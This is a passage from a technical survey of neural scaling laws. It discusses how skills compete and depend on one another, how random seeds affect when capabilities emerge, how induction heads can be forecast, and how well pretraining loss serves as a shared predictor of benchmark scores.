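Natural skills probably differ in how much network size and data they need. Suppose two skills are equally common, but skill A needs 4 hidden units and 8,000 examples, while skill B needs 40 units and 800 examples. A small network with plenty of data learns only A, and a large network with little data learns only B. No single R can produce this rank reversal. A rule hidden among many irrelevant clues might resemble skill A, since it is hard to find but simple to apply. Memorising facts might resemble skill B, because each fact takes up space but may need few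 repetitions. Such differences could explain why Roberts and colleagues found that the best split of compute differs between knowledge questions and code.

### Skills that compete

When researchers train a network on modular addition alone, no other skill can interfere. The skills in multitask parity are nearly as isolated. They share a network, but finding the three input bits that determine the answer to one task doesn't help the network find those for another. An arithmetic word problem doesn't isolate a single skill, because it requires both reading and addition.

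Competition between skills does not necessarily add a dimension. In the Resource model of Liu and colleagues, all skills draw on one pool of learning capacity. If u_i is the part of skill i that the network has not yet learned, then

du_i/dt = −η p_i u_i / (Σ p_j u_j + N₀)

where η sets the overall speed and N₀ represents wasted capacity. More common and less complete skills take a larger share of the pool. The denominator is the same for every skill, so it cancels when one skill's equation is divided by another's, which leaves u_i = C^(p_i). The number C starts at 1 and falls towards 0 during training. It is a shared clock for all the skills. If two skills have frequencies of 0.5 and 0.05, the rarer one is always 37% complete when the more common one reaches 99%, however fast the network learns.

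The clock assumes that the network has room for every skill. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) studied networks without enough room, using a mixture of 32 regression tasks. Each task was made up of features with different weights, and the networks kept the features with the highest utility (the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's weight). A simple task could therefore take priority over a more common task whose weight was spread over many features.

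Small networks briefly learned a rare task each time a batch of it arrived, then lost it while training on the common tasks. Training up to ten times longer did not improve their loss. Larger networks had already fitted the common tasks well, so further training on those tasks changed the parameters less and did not erase the rare task. In this theory, a network learns a rare feature once it is wide enough that the feature's utility exceeds that of the weakest common feature it would otherwise keep. Adding another common task can raise the required width, whereas Both and colleagues found that training networks on sums together with other operations helped. A threshold measured on a task in isolation could therefore be too high or too low for the same task in a mixture.

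### Skills that build on one another

Liu and colleagues also trained a network on three equally common parity tasks. Two used separate pairs of bits, and the third used all four of those bits. The network began to learn the third task as soon as it had learned the other two. When the third task used four unrelated bits instead, the network learned it much later. The third task's frequency and number of relevant bits were the same in both cases, so neither could have predicted the difference.

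When skills depend on one another, a network can also learn common skills after rarer ones. In one simulation with the Resource model, three skills formed a chain in which each became learnable only after the one before it, and the network learned the most common skill last because it was at the end of the chain. Skills could still share one axis if their dependencies imposed the same order whichever resource was scarce, but researchers would have to measure each threshold because they could not calculate it from frequencies.

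Skills can also be so closely linked that they stop being separate. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, describes this by applying percolation theory, which Lubana and colleagues used for their artificial language, to the structure of the data. Every possible input is a point on a grid, and two neighbouring points are joined if the same behaviour gives the right answer for both. With few joins, the points form separate clusters, and each cluster is a skill. At a critical fraction of joins, the cluster sizes follow a power law, with α = 1 for data of many dimensions. This would explain where the power law in the quantization model comes from. Above the critical fraction, one cluster contains most of the data. The network then approximates one large function more and more finely, so k* can no longer be defined as a number of separate skills learned.

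Separate clusters don't guarantee a single axis either, because a network may learn each one gradually. In Brill's theory, a network can divide its capacity between clusters however reduces the loss most, but each cluster's share of the data is fixed by its size. For one common type of network, the tenth-largest cluster gets a tenth as much capacity as the largest, but only a hundredth as much data. If a capacity-limited network and a data-limited network have the same error on the largest cluster, then by Brill's formulas the data-limited network has about ten times the other's error on the tenth-largest. This would violate claim 2, because the two networks would tie on one task but not on another.

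Brill tested the theory on simulated clusters, using a method that predicts each answer from the nearest known example, and the results matched the theory. The method is not a neural network, so the link to language is still a conjecture. Because language models perform such varied tasks, Brill suggests that language consists of many separate clusters. The theory then predicts a data exponent of 0.5, while the corrected Chinchilla fit gives 0.37. Brill takes the gap to mean that language models could learn more efficiently from data, but it could also mean that the theory describes language poorly.

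### Test data and learning algorithms

In modular addition, the same rule gives the answers to the training and test entries. But if a model is trained on holiday photographs and tested on recognising tumours in medical scans, the skill it needs may not be on the list at all, and a larger k* would not help. A milder mismatch, in which the test needs some skills more often than the training data did, would change the average score but not any skill's threshold.

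The learning algorithm affects the exchange rate between resources even when the tasks stay the same. Under plain gradient descent, the update for a skill is proportional to the skill's frequency. Liu and colleagues compared this with SignGD, which uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and so takes steps of a fixed size. Under SignGD, a rare skill makes little progress while a common one dominates the gradient, but it gets the full step once the common skill is complete. Their Domino model is the extreme case, in which skills are learned strictly one after another and each takes the same time.

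The three rules give very different costs for the tenth skill when α = 0.9.

| Rule for the time to learn a skill | Time for the tenth skill relative to the first |
|---|---|
| Equal time for each skill (Domino model) | 10 |
| Inversely proportional to frequency (quantization model) | 79 |
| Inversely proportional to frequency squared (effective frontier with β = 2) | 6,300 |

All three rules give a single order of skills, and in the ideal case the tenth skill needs ten times the parameters under each. The rules differ in how much training time goes with those parameters, and experiments haven't established which rule is correct. Liu and colleagues trained networks on 500 parity skills with Adam, a widely used algorithm, and the results with the best settings fell between the Domino and quantization predictions. Zou and colleagues measured a β of about 2 from the movement of the frontier,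 but estimates from the loss ranged from 1.65 to 2.49 as the frequency distribution changed.

Arithmetic experiments satisfy the assumption of a fixed training algorithm only because experimenters usually hold the algorithm constant. When Liu and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 59 without weight decay, SignGD reached about 90% accuracy on unseen entries within 10,000 steps, while Adam stayed near zero. The assumption could fail when forecasting translation ability across several generations of language models, because developers may change the algorithm between generations. The forecaster would then need a new exchange rate, even if models still acquired skills in the same order.

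### The case for toy models

In *Position*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) defend using models as simple as the one for sparse parity. They want researchers to begin with networks that have several layers but no non-linear steps between them, because researchers can often solve these exactly. If such a network still learns suddenly, the non-linear steps cannot be essential to sudden learning, and the layers' amplification of each other's growth is enough to explain it. They argue that the same feedback helps explain grokking.

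They also explain why real networks can behave as if skills were independent. When frequencies are far enough apart, a network finishes learning a common skill before it makes noticeable progress on a rarer one, so the two have little chance to interact. This separation weakens for rarer skills. Suppose every skill starts at a ten-thousandth of its full strength and α = 0.9. According to the formula for s_k, skill 1 reaches 90% of its full strength well before skill 2 reaches 10%. But skill 5 reaches 10% before skill 4 reaches 90%, and the overlap increases from there. An experiment with five skills is therefore a favourable test of independence, whereas language may involve thousands of skills with similar frequencies.

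The strongest argument for toy models is that their predictions can be proved wrong. The figures of 800 examples and four hidden units came from networks with one skill and could have been wrong for networks with five. Huang and colleagues tested a prediction from their regression tasks on language models by adding new tasks at controlled frequencies to the training text of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex, and these models also showed less interference between tasks. This supports the toy model's account of why some tasks need a larger network. It is not evidence that different language tasks share an exchange rate between parameters and data, because rare and complex tasks could need larger networks even without a shared rate.

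## Whether resources or chance decide when a capability appears

A scaling law based on an effective resource assumes that networks trained with the same resources and settings end up with about the same abilities. But training also involves chance, because a random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, sets a network's initial weights and usually the order of its training examples. If the seed determines whether a network learns a task, no formula in N, D and T can predict the result of a single run.

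### Two clusters of outcomes

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports results from hundreds of networks at each size. The addition results already described came from transformers trained with 200 different random seeds per size. They trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on adding 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into one cluster that handled the longer numbers and another that mostly failed.

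As network size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of networks scoring above 20% and the average score of those networks rose much more gradually. Highly successful networks did appear abruptly, at three layers or at two attention heads per layer, which the researchers interpret as the minimum capacity for the task. Most networks succeeded only at sizes well above that minimum.

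Larger networks were not always more likely to succeed. In a counting task with 250 seeds per size, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the networks got wider. The successful networks kept improving with width, so the average fell because a smaller share of networks succeeded. An effective resource that always rises with N cannot reproduce this drop.

Because training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, the researchers started with Qwen2.5, a family of public language models. They randomized the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer, then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU-style questions. For the 500-million-parameter model, they used 80 seeds for each mixture.

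- With 5% questions, most networks scored close to zero on MMLU.
- With 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more, where 25% is the score from guessing.
- With more than 20%, all 80 networks scored around the guessing level or above.

At 10% questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored at about the guessing level or higher with every seed. A score near zero means the network did not give a valid answer option, so the two clusters mainly separate networks that had relearned the answer format from those that had not. All the networks kept the same pretrained lower layers, so the spread of their scores may differ from that of 80 models trained independently from the start.

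Chance played a different role in a grammar task, where larger networks followed one rule more consistently but their size did not determine which rule they learned. "The boy who can swim is tired" becomes a question by moving "is" to the front, but a network could also learn the wrong rule of moving the first auxiliary verb, which here is "can". The question examples in the training data fitted both rules. When 90% of the other sentences favoured the correct rule, three-layer networks scored around 70% on sentences where the rules give different results. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they applied the wrong rule every time.

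### What one run per size would suggest

Suppose a network either learns a task or fails, and the odds of success double whenever R doubles.

| R | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 to 2 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Even | 0.50 |
| 8 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |

A researcher who trains one network at each value of R has a 43% chance of seeing only failures up to some point and only successes after it. That looks like a sharp threshold, although the probability of success changes gradually. The apparent threshold could fall between R = 1 and R = 2 or between R = 8 and R = 16, so two researchers could disagree about it by a factor of eight. The chance that some larger network fails where a smaller one succeeded is 54%. Using the same seed at every size doesn't help, because a seed produces unrelated initial weights in networks of different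 sizes.

Averages over a few runs have a similar problem. At R = 2, three networks all fail 30% of the time, and at R = 8, three networks all succeed 30% of the time. If the researcher trains many networks but reports only the most common result, that result switches from failure to success at R = 4. Only the success rate over many seeds shows the gradual rise. Even detecting two clusters takes several runs. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), which studied the training of AI agents, found signs of two clusters with ten seeds but not with five, and the ten-seed result was still not statistically significant by the usual standard.

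The three claims about R could still hold in a weaker form, in which R determines the probability that a training run succeeds. Claim 2 would then require networks with the same R to have the same success rate on any given task, but not the same result in every run. Suppose two networks have the same R, and each has a 50% chance of learning each of two unrelated tasks. Chance alone would produce a rank reversal, in which each network learns only the task that the other fails to learn, in one pair of networks out of eight on average. A reversal between single runs, like the ones in Billa's table of learning times, is therefore weak evidence against claim 2 unless it recurs across seeds.

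### Ten seeds of a language model

*PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes, which made a test with real language models possible. Runs of the same size differ in both their initial weights and the order of their training data, so either could contribute to differences in their results.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these models, which have 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model read a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, and had to supply that number. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models of each size succeeded by the end of training. At smaller sizes, only some did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average, but the timing still varied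 between models of the same size.

Ten successes out of ten do not show that success is certain, because a true probability of 0.74 would still produce ten in a row about 5% of the time. The result also comes from a single prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues compared several copying prompts at 410 million parameters, they kept only the seven of ten models that solved every prompt.

### Learning where to look

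In one 410-million-parameter run, the probability of the correct number stayed near zero for most of training and then rose quickly to about 0.6. During that rise, two attention heads that had spread their attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens became focused, one on the previous token and the other on the token to copy from the earlier string.

To check whether these patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, leaving the rest of the earlier model unchanged. Copying the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model could therefore do most of the other necessary processing, but its heads did not attend to the right tokens. The researchers found similar results for repeating a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list,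 and working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, compares attention heads to lottery tickets. If each head had an independent 2% chance of finding a pattern, a model with 32 heads would find it 48% of the time and one with 128 heads 92% of the time. The probability of success would then rise smoothly with model size, but the outcome of any single run would remain uncertain. The real process is more complicated because several heads usually have to learn patterns that work together.

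The lottery comparison also suggests that the number of parameters is an incomplete measure of size. Baherwani and colleagues tested this with two artificial tasks:

- In the first, a form of sparse parity, each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits. One-layer transformers learned this reliably, but those with eight or twelve layers had not learned it after 10,000 steps.
- In the second, a row of cells changed step by step according to a hidden rule, which the network had to infer. One layer was not enough, and performance improved steadily as they added layers.

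Extra layers add parameters, so more parameters hurt on one task and helped on the other. This rank reversal appears in averages over three seeds, so it is harder to dismiss as chance than a reversal between single runs. The best network shape here also depends on the task, which makes it harder to defend claim 2 by restricting R to networks with a well-chosen shape.

### Forecasting a single run

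Chance would matter less to a forecaster if its effects became visible early in training. Howe tested this in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) with induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. Induction relies on the two kinds of attention head that Baherwani and colleagues found in their copying task. The head that attends to the previous token develops first, so it can serve as an early sign of induction.

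Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. All of them learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning signal appeared a median of 975 steps earlier, and networks that showed it sooner almost always learned induction sooner (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

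Howe then fixed a rule that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the signal, and tested it on new networks. The rule was correct for all ten seeds of a wider network trained on text with less repetition, and for nine of ten in a different artificial language. It failed at half the learning rate, where the gap was 2.3 times as long. Howe replaced it with a rule that induction appears at about 1.19 times the step at which the signal appears. A range around this ratio held for all five seeds at a new learning rate.

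The signal can also be a false alarm. Howe built a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, and trained ten networks that had no opportunity to learn induction, yet the signal appeared in all ten. Counting the signal only when copying also showed an early improvement at the same time removed the false alarms.

Every seed in the main experiment succeeded, so these results concern when a network learns, not whether it does. The slowest seed took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest. Forecasting is harder for the grammar task and the small Pythia models, where some seeds never succeed.

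### The nucleation rate law

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, proposes a law that includes both chance and resources. Water starts to freeze when enough molecules happen to line up into a small crystal, a process called nucleation. Dong treats a capability as the result of a similar coincidence, in which the last missing parts of a circuit (a group of attention heads that work together) fall into place at the same time. The rate at which this happens is

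rate = free heads × attempts per step × drive × e^(−βK) − destruction

K is the number of missing parts, and β sets how much each one slows formation. The drive depends on the share of relevant material in the training data and is zero below a minimum share. Destruction covers whatever breaks up partly formed circuits.

If the rate J is constant and success is a rare random event, the probability of success by step T is 1 − e^(−JT). This probability is 20% when JT is 0.22 and 80% when JT is 1.61, so a sevenfold increase in either the rate or the training time raises it from 20% to 80%. JT would then be an effective resource that determines the probability of success. Dong's experiments on artificial tasks, with 60 seeds per setting, suggest that the formula doesn't always apply. Waiting times followed the random pattern only when the capability was hard to form, and were nearly the same for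 every seed when it was easy.

The resource terms have had only a small test. Dong measured the effects of batch size, the share of relevant data and earlier training separately, then predicted three new combinations. The errors were 1.3%, 8.4% and 112%. The largest was near the minimum share of relevant data, below which more data did not help. Dong also continued training the 70-million-parameter Pythia model on ordinary text mixed with repeated passages. The model always learned induction when repeated passages made up 35% or more of the mix, but never at 20%, even with eight times as many tokens per step. An R that counts only total tokens would leave out the effect of the share of repeated passages.

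Dong's most accurate forecasts use a different part of the theory. The law implies that the time a circuit takes to form should be a fixed multiple of the time its first part takes. From five Pythia models, Dong estimated that induction appears at 1.241 times the training step at which the previous-token head forms. Using the same ratio, Dong predicted when induction would appear in six other Pythia models, with a median error of 5.0% and no error above 25%. The ratio was 1.244 in OLMo-1B, a model from a different developer.

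Five of the six new models were versions of Pythia trained on data with duplicates removed, which makes the test easier than it would be with six unrelated models. The timing is also less precise than a 5% error implies. Howe found that Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters all learned induction between the same two public checkpoints, at steps 512 and 1,000, so Dong had to estimate the exact step by interpolation. A guess of step 716 for every model would be off by at most 40% if the true step was anywhere in that gap. Dong also tried other thresholds and interpolation methods, which gave median errors between 4.4% and 13.0%.

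The evidence is weaker for the exponential dependence on K than for the ratio. Across circuits of two to four parts, an exponential, a power law and a straight line fit the data about equally well. Dong also withdrew measurements from one artificial task after finding that networks could solve its harder versions with a two-part shortcut.

### How far to trust the forecasts

Each preprint dates from July 2026 and has a single author, and neither reports a replication by another group. Howe recorded each forecasting rule in a public code repository before training the test networks, which gives some protection against rules adjusted afterwards, although no outside registry holds the plan. Dong also reports fixing the constant before measuring the test models, but the Pythia checkpoints were already public, so readers must rely more on Dong's account of the order of events.

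Both records of advance forecasts cover only induction. Dong finds that the same β is consistent with the timing of a second capability, working out which person a sentence refers to, but made that comparison after seeing the results. The ratios of 1.19 and 1.24 are similar, but this is not a replication, because Howe's signal starts at an attention score of 0.10 and Dong's at 0.5, and the ratio depends on the starting score.

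Dong presents the forecasts as a counterexample to Baherwani and colleagues' finding that timing depends randomly on the seed, but the two results are compatible. A seed can make the timing unpredictable before training starts, and an early signal during training can then reveal much of the seed's effect.

### Internal signals and external resources

An internal signal can predict a capability accurately even if no single resource axis exists. Suppose the previous-token head forms at step 500 in a small model, so Dong's ratio predicts induction at step 620. In a model ten times larger, the head might form at step 250 or at step 1,000, and the ratio would predict induction at step 310 or step 1,240. The ratio would be equally accurate in either case, so its accuracy doesn't show how parameters trade off against training steps. A forecaster also has to start the training run to observe the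 signal. As with the weight norm in the arithmetic experiments, predicting the signal from the planned resources would require a separate law.

The Pythia results suggest that the exchange rate between model size and training differs between related abilities. Dong measured a harder task, in which a model learns labels from a few examples in its prompt. The 160-million-parameter model learned this task at about step 12,400 and the 410-million-parameter model at about step 3,900, 3.2 times sooner. Both models learned induction between steps 512 and 1,000, so their timing on that ability differed by at most a factor of two. No product N^a T^b with fixed exponents fits both abilities, although a formula whose exponents change during training could. The difference between the abilities might also be due to chance in these particular runs. Measuring both abilities in the ten-seed versions of these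 two models would show whether the difference is larger than the variation between seeds.

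## Pretraining loss as a common axis for language benchmarks

Pretraining loss is the best-supported candidate for a shared axis across language benchmarks. Two models can reach the same loss with very different parameter counts and amounts of training data. If loss alone determines performance, these models should score the same on every benchmark.

### Equal loss, equal scores

The 2024 paper *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* tested this idea with models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens from the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested it about every 43 billion tokens. Their twelve benchmarks covered six kinds of task in each language, including general knowledge, reading comprehension, exam questions and mathematical word problems.

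The three models' scores followed the same curve on each benchmark when plotted against loss, but different curves when plotted against training compute.

On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. Two of these four were exams (MMLU and a Chinese counterpart) and two were the GSM8K word problems in English and Chinese, so the shared threshold covers only two kinds of test. The researchers suspect that these four differ from the other eight in difficulty, because scores on a reading test with the same multiple-choice format as MMLU improved from the start.

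On the exams, the Brier score improved even before loss reached 2.2, but this did not mean that the models could identify correct answers. Lower Brier scores are better. On a four-option test, a model that always gives the first option a probability of 1 scores 1.5, while a model that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one, so the researchers counted only scores below 0.75 as progress.

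Because checkpoints from three long runs are not independent, the researchers also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. Their results also fell largely on one curve for each benchmark. The smaller models stayed near chance on the four hard benchmarks, so they don't provide a second test of the threshold.

The researchers also read losses and scores for four LLaMA models from Meta off published charts. Most points lay on shared curves, but during the first tenth of its training, the 65-billion-parameter model scored worse than smaller models with the same loss. The researchers suggest that smoothing of the published charts might explain this, but they had no checkpoints with which to test this.

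### From loss to parameters and data

A developer chooses N and D but can only measure the loss after training. The weight norm in the arithmetic experiments had the same drawback. For loss, however, the loss law already provides a formula. Solving it for D gives the number of tokens that a model with N parameters needs to reach a loss of L:

D = (B / (L − E − A/N^α))^(1/β)

The following values use the corrected Chinchilla constants and a target loss of 2.2.

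| Parameters | Size penalty | Data penalty allowed | Tokens needed | Compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.309 | 0.071 | 1.6 trillion | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| 6 billion | 0.191 | 0.189 | 110 billion | 4.0 × 10^21 |
| 32 billion | 0.106 | 0.274 | 40 billion | 7.8 × 10^21 |

The compute needed differs by a factor of 3.6 across model sizes, and the middle size needs the least, so a loss threshold does not correspond to a single compute threshold. A model with fewer than about 830 million parameters would never reach a loss of 2.2.

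These figures only illustrate the method, because the constants were fitted to Chinchilla's training text. In the 2024 experiment, a model with 6 billion parameters and 250 billion tokens still scored near chance on the hard benchmarks, although the table would put it well past the point where loss reaches 2.2. A forecaster has to refit the constants for each corpus of training text.

The law also describes only well-tuned models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted it to transformers with 4 to 34 million parameters. They saw no law when they tried 4 training settings at each scale, but with 256 the law accurately predicted the loss of larger models. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings. Only 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A forecaster who tunes small models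 carelessly will therefore misjudge how much size helps.

If each benchmark's score follows a single curve against pretraining loss, the split of compute between parameters and data that gives the lowest loss is also best for every task. But Roberts and colleagues found that the best parameter count differs between skills by nearly 50%. Both claims can be approximately true, because loss hardly changes near the best split. Under the corrected law, giving Chinchilla 50% more parameters and a third less data raises its predicted loss by only about 0.001. If losses on individual skills are similarly flat, a chart of benchmark scores would not show that the best splits differ.

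### Loss-to-loss laws

Benchmark accuracy is a coarse measure, so later work has compared losses directly. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, measured a model's loss on the correct answer to each benchmark question and related it to its loss on ordinary text. Their formula is

L_test = K (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

E_text and E_test are the lowest losses that models trained on a given corpus can reach on the text and the benchmark, respectively. K and κ set how quickly the benchmark loss falls as the text loss falls.

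This is claim 2 in mathematical form. If the text comes from the training corpus, the loss law gives L_text − E_text = A/N^α + B/D^β, and therefore

L_test = K (A/N^α + B/D^β)^κ + E_test

Each benchmark has its own K, κ and E_test, but model size N and training data D enter every formula through the same sum. Extra data can therefore make up for a smaller model at the same rate on every benchmark, and a model that does better on one benchmark does better on all of them.

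Mayilvahanan and colleagues used over 6,000 checkpoints to find out what changes these curves. They compared Llama, a transformer, with the sequential design Mamba. They also varied model size, the length of text the model reads at once, the tokenizer (which divides text into tokens) and several training settings. None of these moved the curves much, but changing the corpus did.

The table shows losses for models with about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens. The text loss is an average over five corpora. C4 is a cleaned collection of web pages, and FineWeb-Edu is a collection chosen for educational content. The Pile version combines many kinds of sources and excludes copyrighted material.

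| Training corpus | Model | Text loss | HellaSwag loss | MMLU loss | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.68 |

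The two Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same text loss, but the FineWeb-Edu model has a far lower loss on MMLU, while the C4 model has a slightly lower loss on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a described event continues. Because the models have the same size and about the same amount of data, no R computed from N and D alone could reproduce this rank reversal. The two architectures are much closer when trained on the same corpus, differing by 0.16 on average on FineWeb-Edu.

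These laws describe loss on correct answers, which can fall without any gain in accuracy. The Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu never beat chance on one set of science questions, but their loss on the correct answers still followed the formula. The experiment therefore supports pretraining loss as a common axis, but it doesn't show the loss at which a capability appears.

### Repeated and paraphrased text

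Models can also reach the same loss by reusing text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on samples of one corpus. In some runs, they repeated the sample. In others, they added paraphrases of it written by another language model. They replaced D in the loss law with an effective number of tokens:

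D_eff = D + ηD′

D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens, and η, between 0 and 1, is the value of each one relative to a fresh token. η falls as D′ grows, so the benefit of reuse levels off. For a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion fresh tokens, the fitted constants imply that four passes over the text are worth about 37 billion fresh tokens. Endless repetition would be worth about 60 billion, and endless paraphrasing only about 21 billion.

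The limit is lower for larger models and for models that already have more data per parameter. The amount of new text that reused text can replace therefore depends on model size, N, and a product of powers with fixed exponents cannot express that dependence. Loss already includes this effect, so it may still work as a shared axis even when no simple formula based on the resources does.

Qin and colleagues then plotted benchmark performance against loss on held-out text. Models of all sizes fell on one curve, whether they had trained on fresh, repeated or paraphrased text. The main results are mean accuracy on five benchmarks and mean loss on the correct answers for harder ones, where small models would score near chance. An average can follow one curve even if the individual benchmarks deviate from it in opposite directions, so these results are weaker evidence for claim 2 than a single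 curve for each benchmark would be.

### Choosing the text that defines the axis

Comparing models trained on different corpora requires measuring their loss on the same text, and the choice of text can change the result. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they plotted HellaSwag scores against loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models appeared much better at HellaSwag for a given loss.

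On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on RedPajama looked better than models trained on C4 at the same loss when loss was measured on C4, but worse when it was measured on code. This is probably because RedPajama includes code and C4 contains very little. Training on code lowers a model's loss on code without improving its conversational ability as much, so the RedPajama models look worse on CoQA than their code loss would suggest.

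Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, found a similar problem in publicly available models. Some had the same average loss on a shared set of benchmark text but different scores on MMLU. To make loss a better predictor, they gave more weight to the tokens in that text that were more relevant to an ability. They fitted the weights to the scores of existing models, then predicted the scores of others with a mean squared error of around 0.001, or a typical error of about 3 percentage points.

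This may be useful for forecasting, but if mathematics and general knowledge need different weights, they do not share one axis, even though both axes are computed from losses on the same text. The weights also come from observed scores, so a forecaster cannot obtain them for an ability that no model has yet shown.

### Weight decay and later training

Models with similar losses can also differ because of their training settings, even when the corpus is fixed. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on examples of particular tasks.

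In one group of billion-parameter models trained on 140 tokens per parameter, weight decays of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 gave pretraining losses of 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706. After fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks, the two models with higher losses did noticeably better than the one with the lowest. Han and colleagues found that a higher-loss model outperformed a lower-loss one in three of their five groups. Each group had at most ten models, too few to estimate the correlation reliably, but a clear reversal is enough to show that pretraining loss does not fully determine performance after fine-tuning.

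Mayilvahanan and colleagues found no effect of weight decay on their curves, but they tried only two values, 0.033 and 0.1, and did not fine-tune the models. Both results could therefore be right, since a model's loss may determine what it can do immediately after pretraining but not how well it learns afterwards. Han and colleagues suggest one cause. With more weight decay, a simple classifier could more easily identify a text's topic and sentiment from the model's internal activity, so fine-tuning might start from more useful representations.

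This matters for forecasts because developers usually train a language model further before releasing it, and pretraining loss can at best predict one stage of its training.

### Irregular scaling on most benchmarks

A single curve for each benchmark would be most useful if it had a simple shape. Lourie, Hu and Cho tested this by re-examining 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They looked for scores that followed a curve such as

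score = a e^(cL) + b

where L is the loss and a, b and c are constants for the task. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved in this smooth and predictable way. They sorted the other 28 into five categories, which have different implications for a shared axis.

| Category | Change in score as loss falls | Could loss still determine the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Gets worse | Yes, but a lower loss does not help |
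| Nonmonotonic | Rises and falls | Yes, but a lower loss helps only in places |
| Noisy | Improves, with wide scatter | Only if the scatter comes from measurement error |
| Trendless | Shows no clear pattern | Unclear, since all the models may be on a flat part of the curve |
| Breakthrough | Stays flat, then rises sharply | Yes, but the flat part does not show where the rise will begin |

A breakthrough task would fail this test even if every model followed the same curve, so 39% is not the share of tasks that depend on loss. Inverse and nonmonotonic tasks contradict the version of claim 2 in which more of R always helps, although two models with the same loss could still get the same score on them.

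A task's category can also depend on the experiment. Lourie, Hu and Cho had results from a second set of models for ten tasks, and three of those tasks behaved differently with the second set. A test of common-sense questions changed from nonmonotonic to predictable, possibly because the two studies used different numbers of answer options. A set of yes-or-no questions looked trendless in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

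### Easy and hard questions in one benchmark

A benchmark score can also stay flat while the model's answers are changing. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, divided the 14,042 questions in MMLU into ten groups by difficulty and tested 56 models. As compute increased, performance on easy questions rose, fell, then rose again, while performance on the hardest questions fell before rising. The two patterns roughly cancelled out until both were rising, at about the point where overall accuracy began to rise sharply.

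An invented example with equal numbers of easy and hard questions shows the effect.

| Model | Easy questions correct | Hard questions correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| 3 | 35% | 15% | 25% |
| 4 (largest) | 50% | 30% | 40% |

The average score seems to show a threshold between models 3 and 4, but scores on both groups of questions were already changing before it. If 80% of the questions were easy, the averages would be 28%, 34%, 31% and 46%, and the flat stretch would disappear. The apparent threshold therefore depends partly on which questions the exam includes.

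Wu and Lo attribute the fall on hard questions to distractors, which are features that lead a better but still limited model to a wrong answer. One question asks where heat does not flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of 0.18 to the correct answer and 0.29 to the answer that would be right without the word "not". A model has to understand part of the question to make this mistake.

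Cancellation may contribute to the loss threshold on MMLU, but Wu and Lo used compute rather than loss as their axis, so they did not test this directly. Cancellation is a less natural explanation for GSM8K, where models write out an answer instead of choosing between options. The GSM8K score could stay near zero while the model improves because the model must get several steps right in a row.

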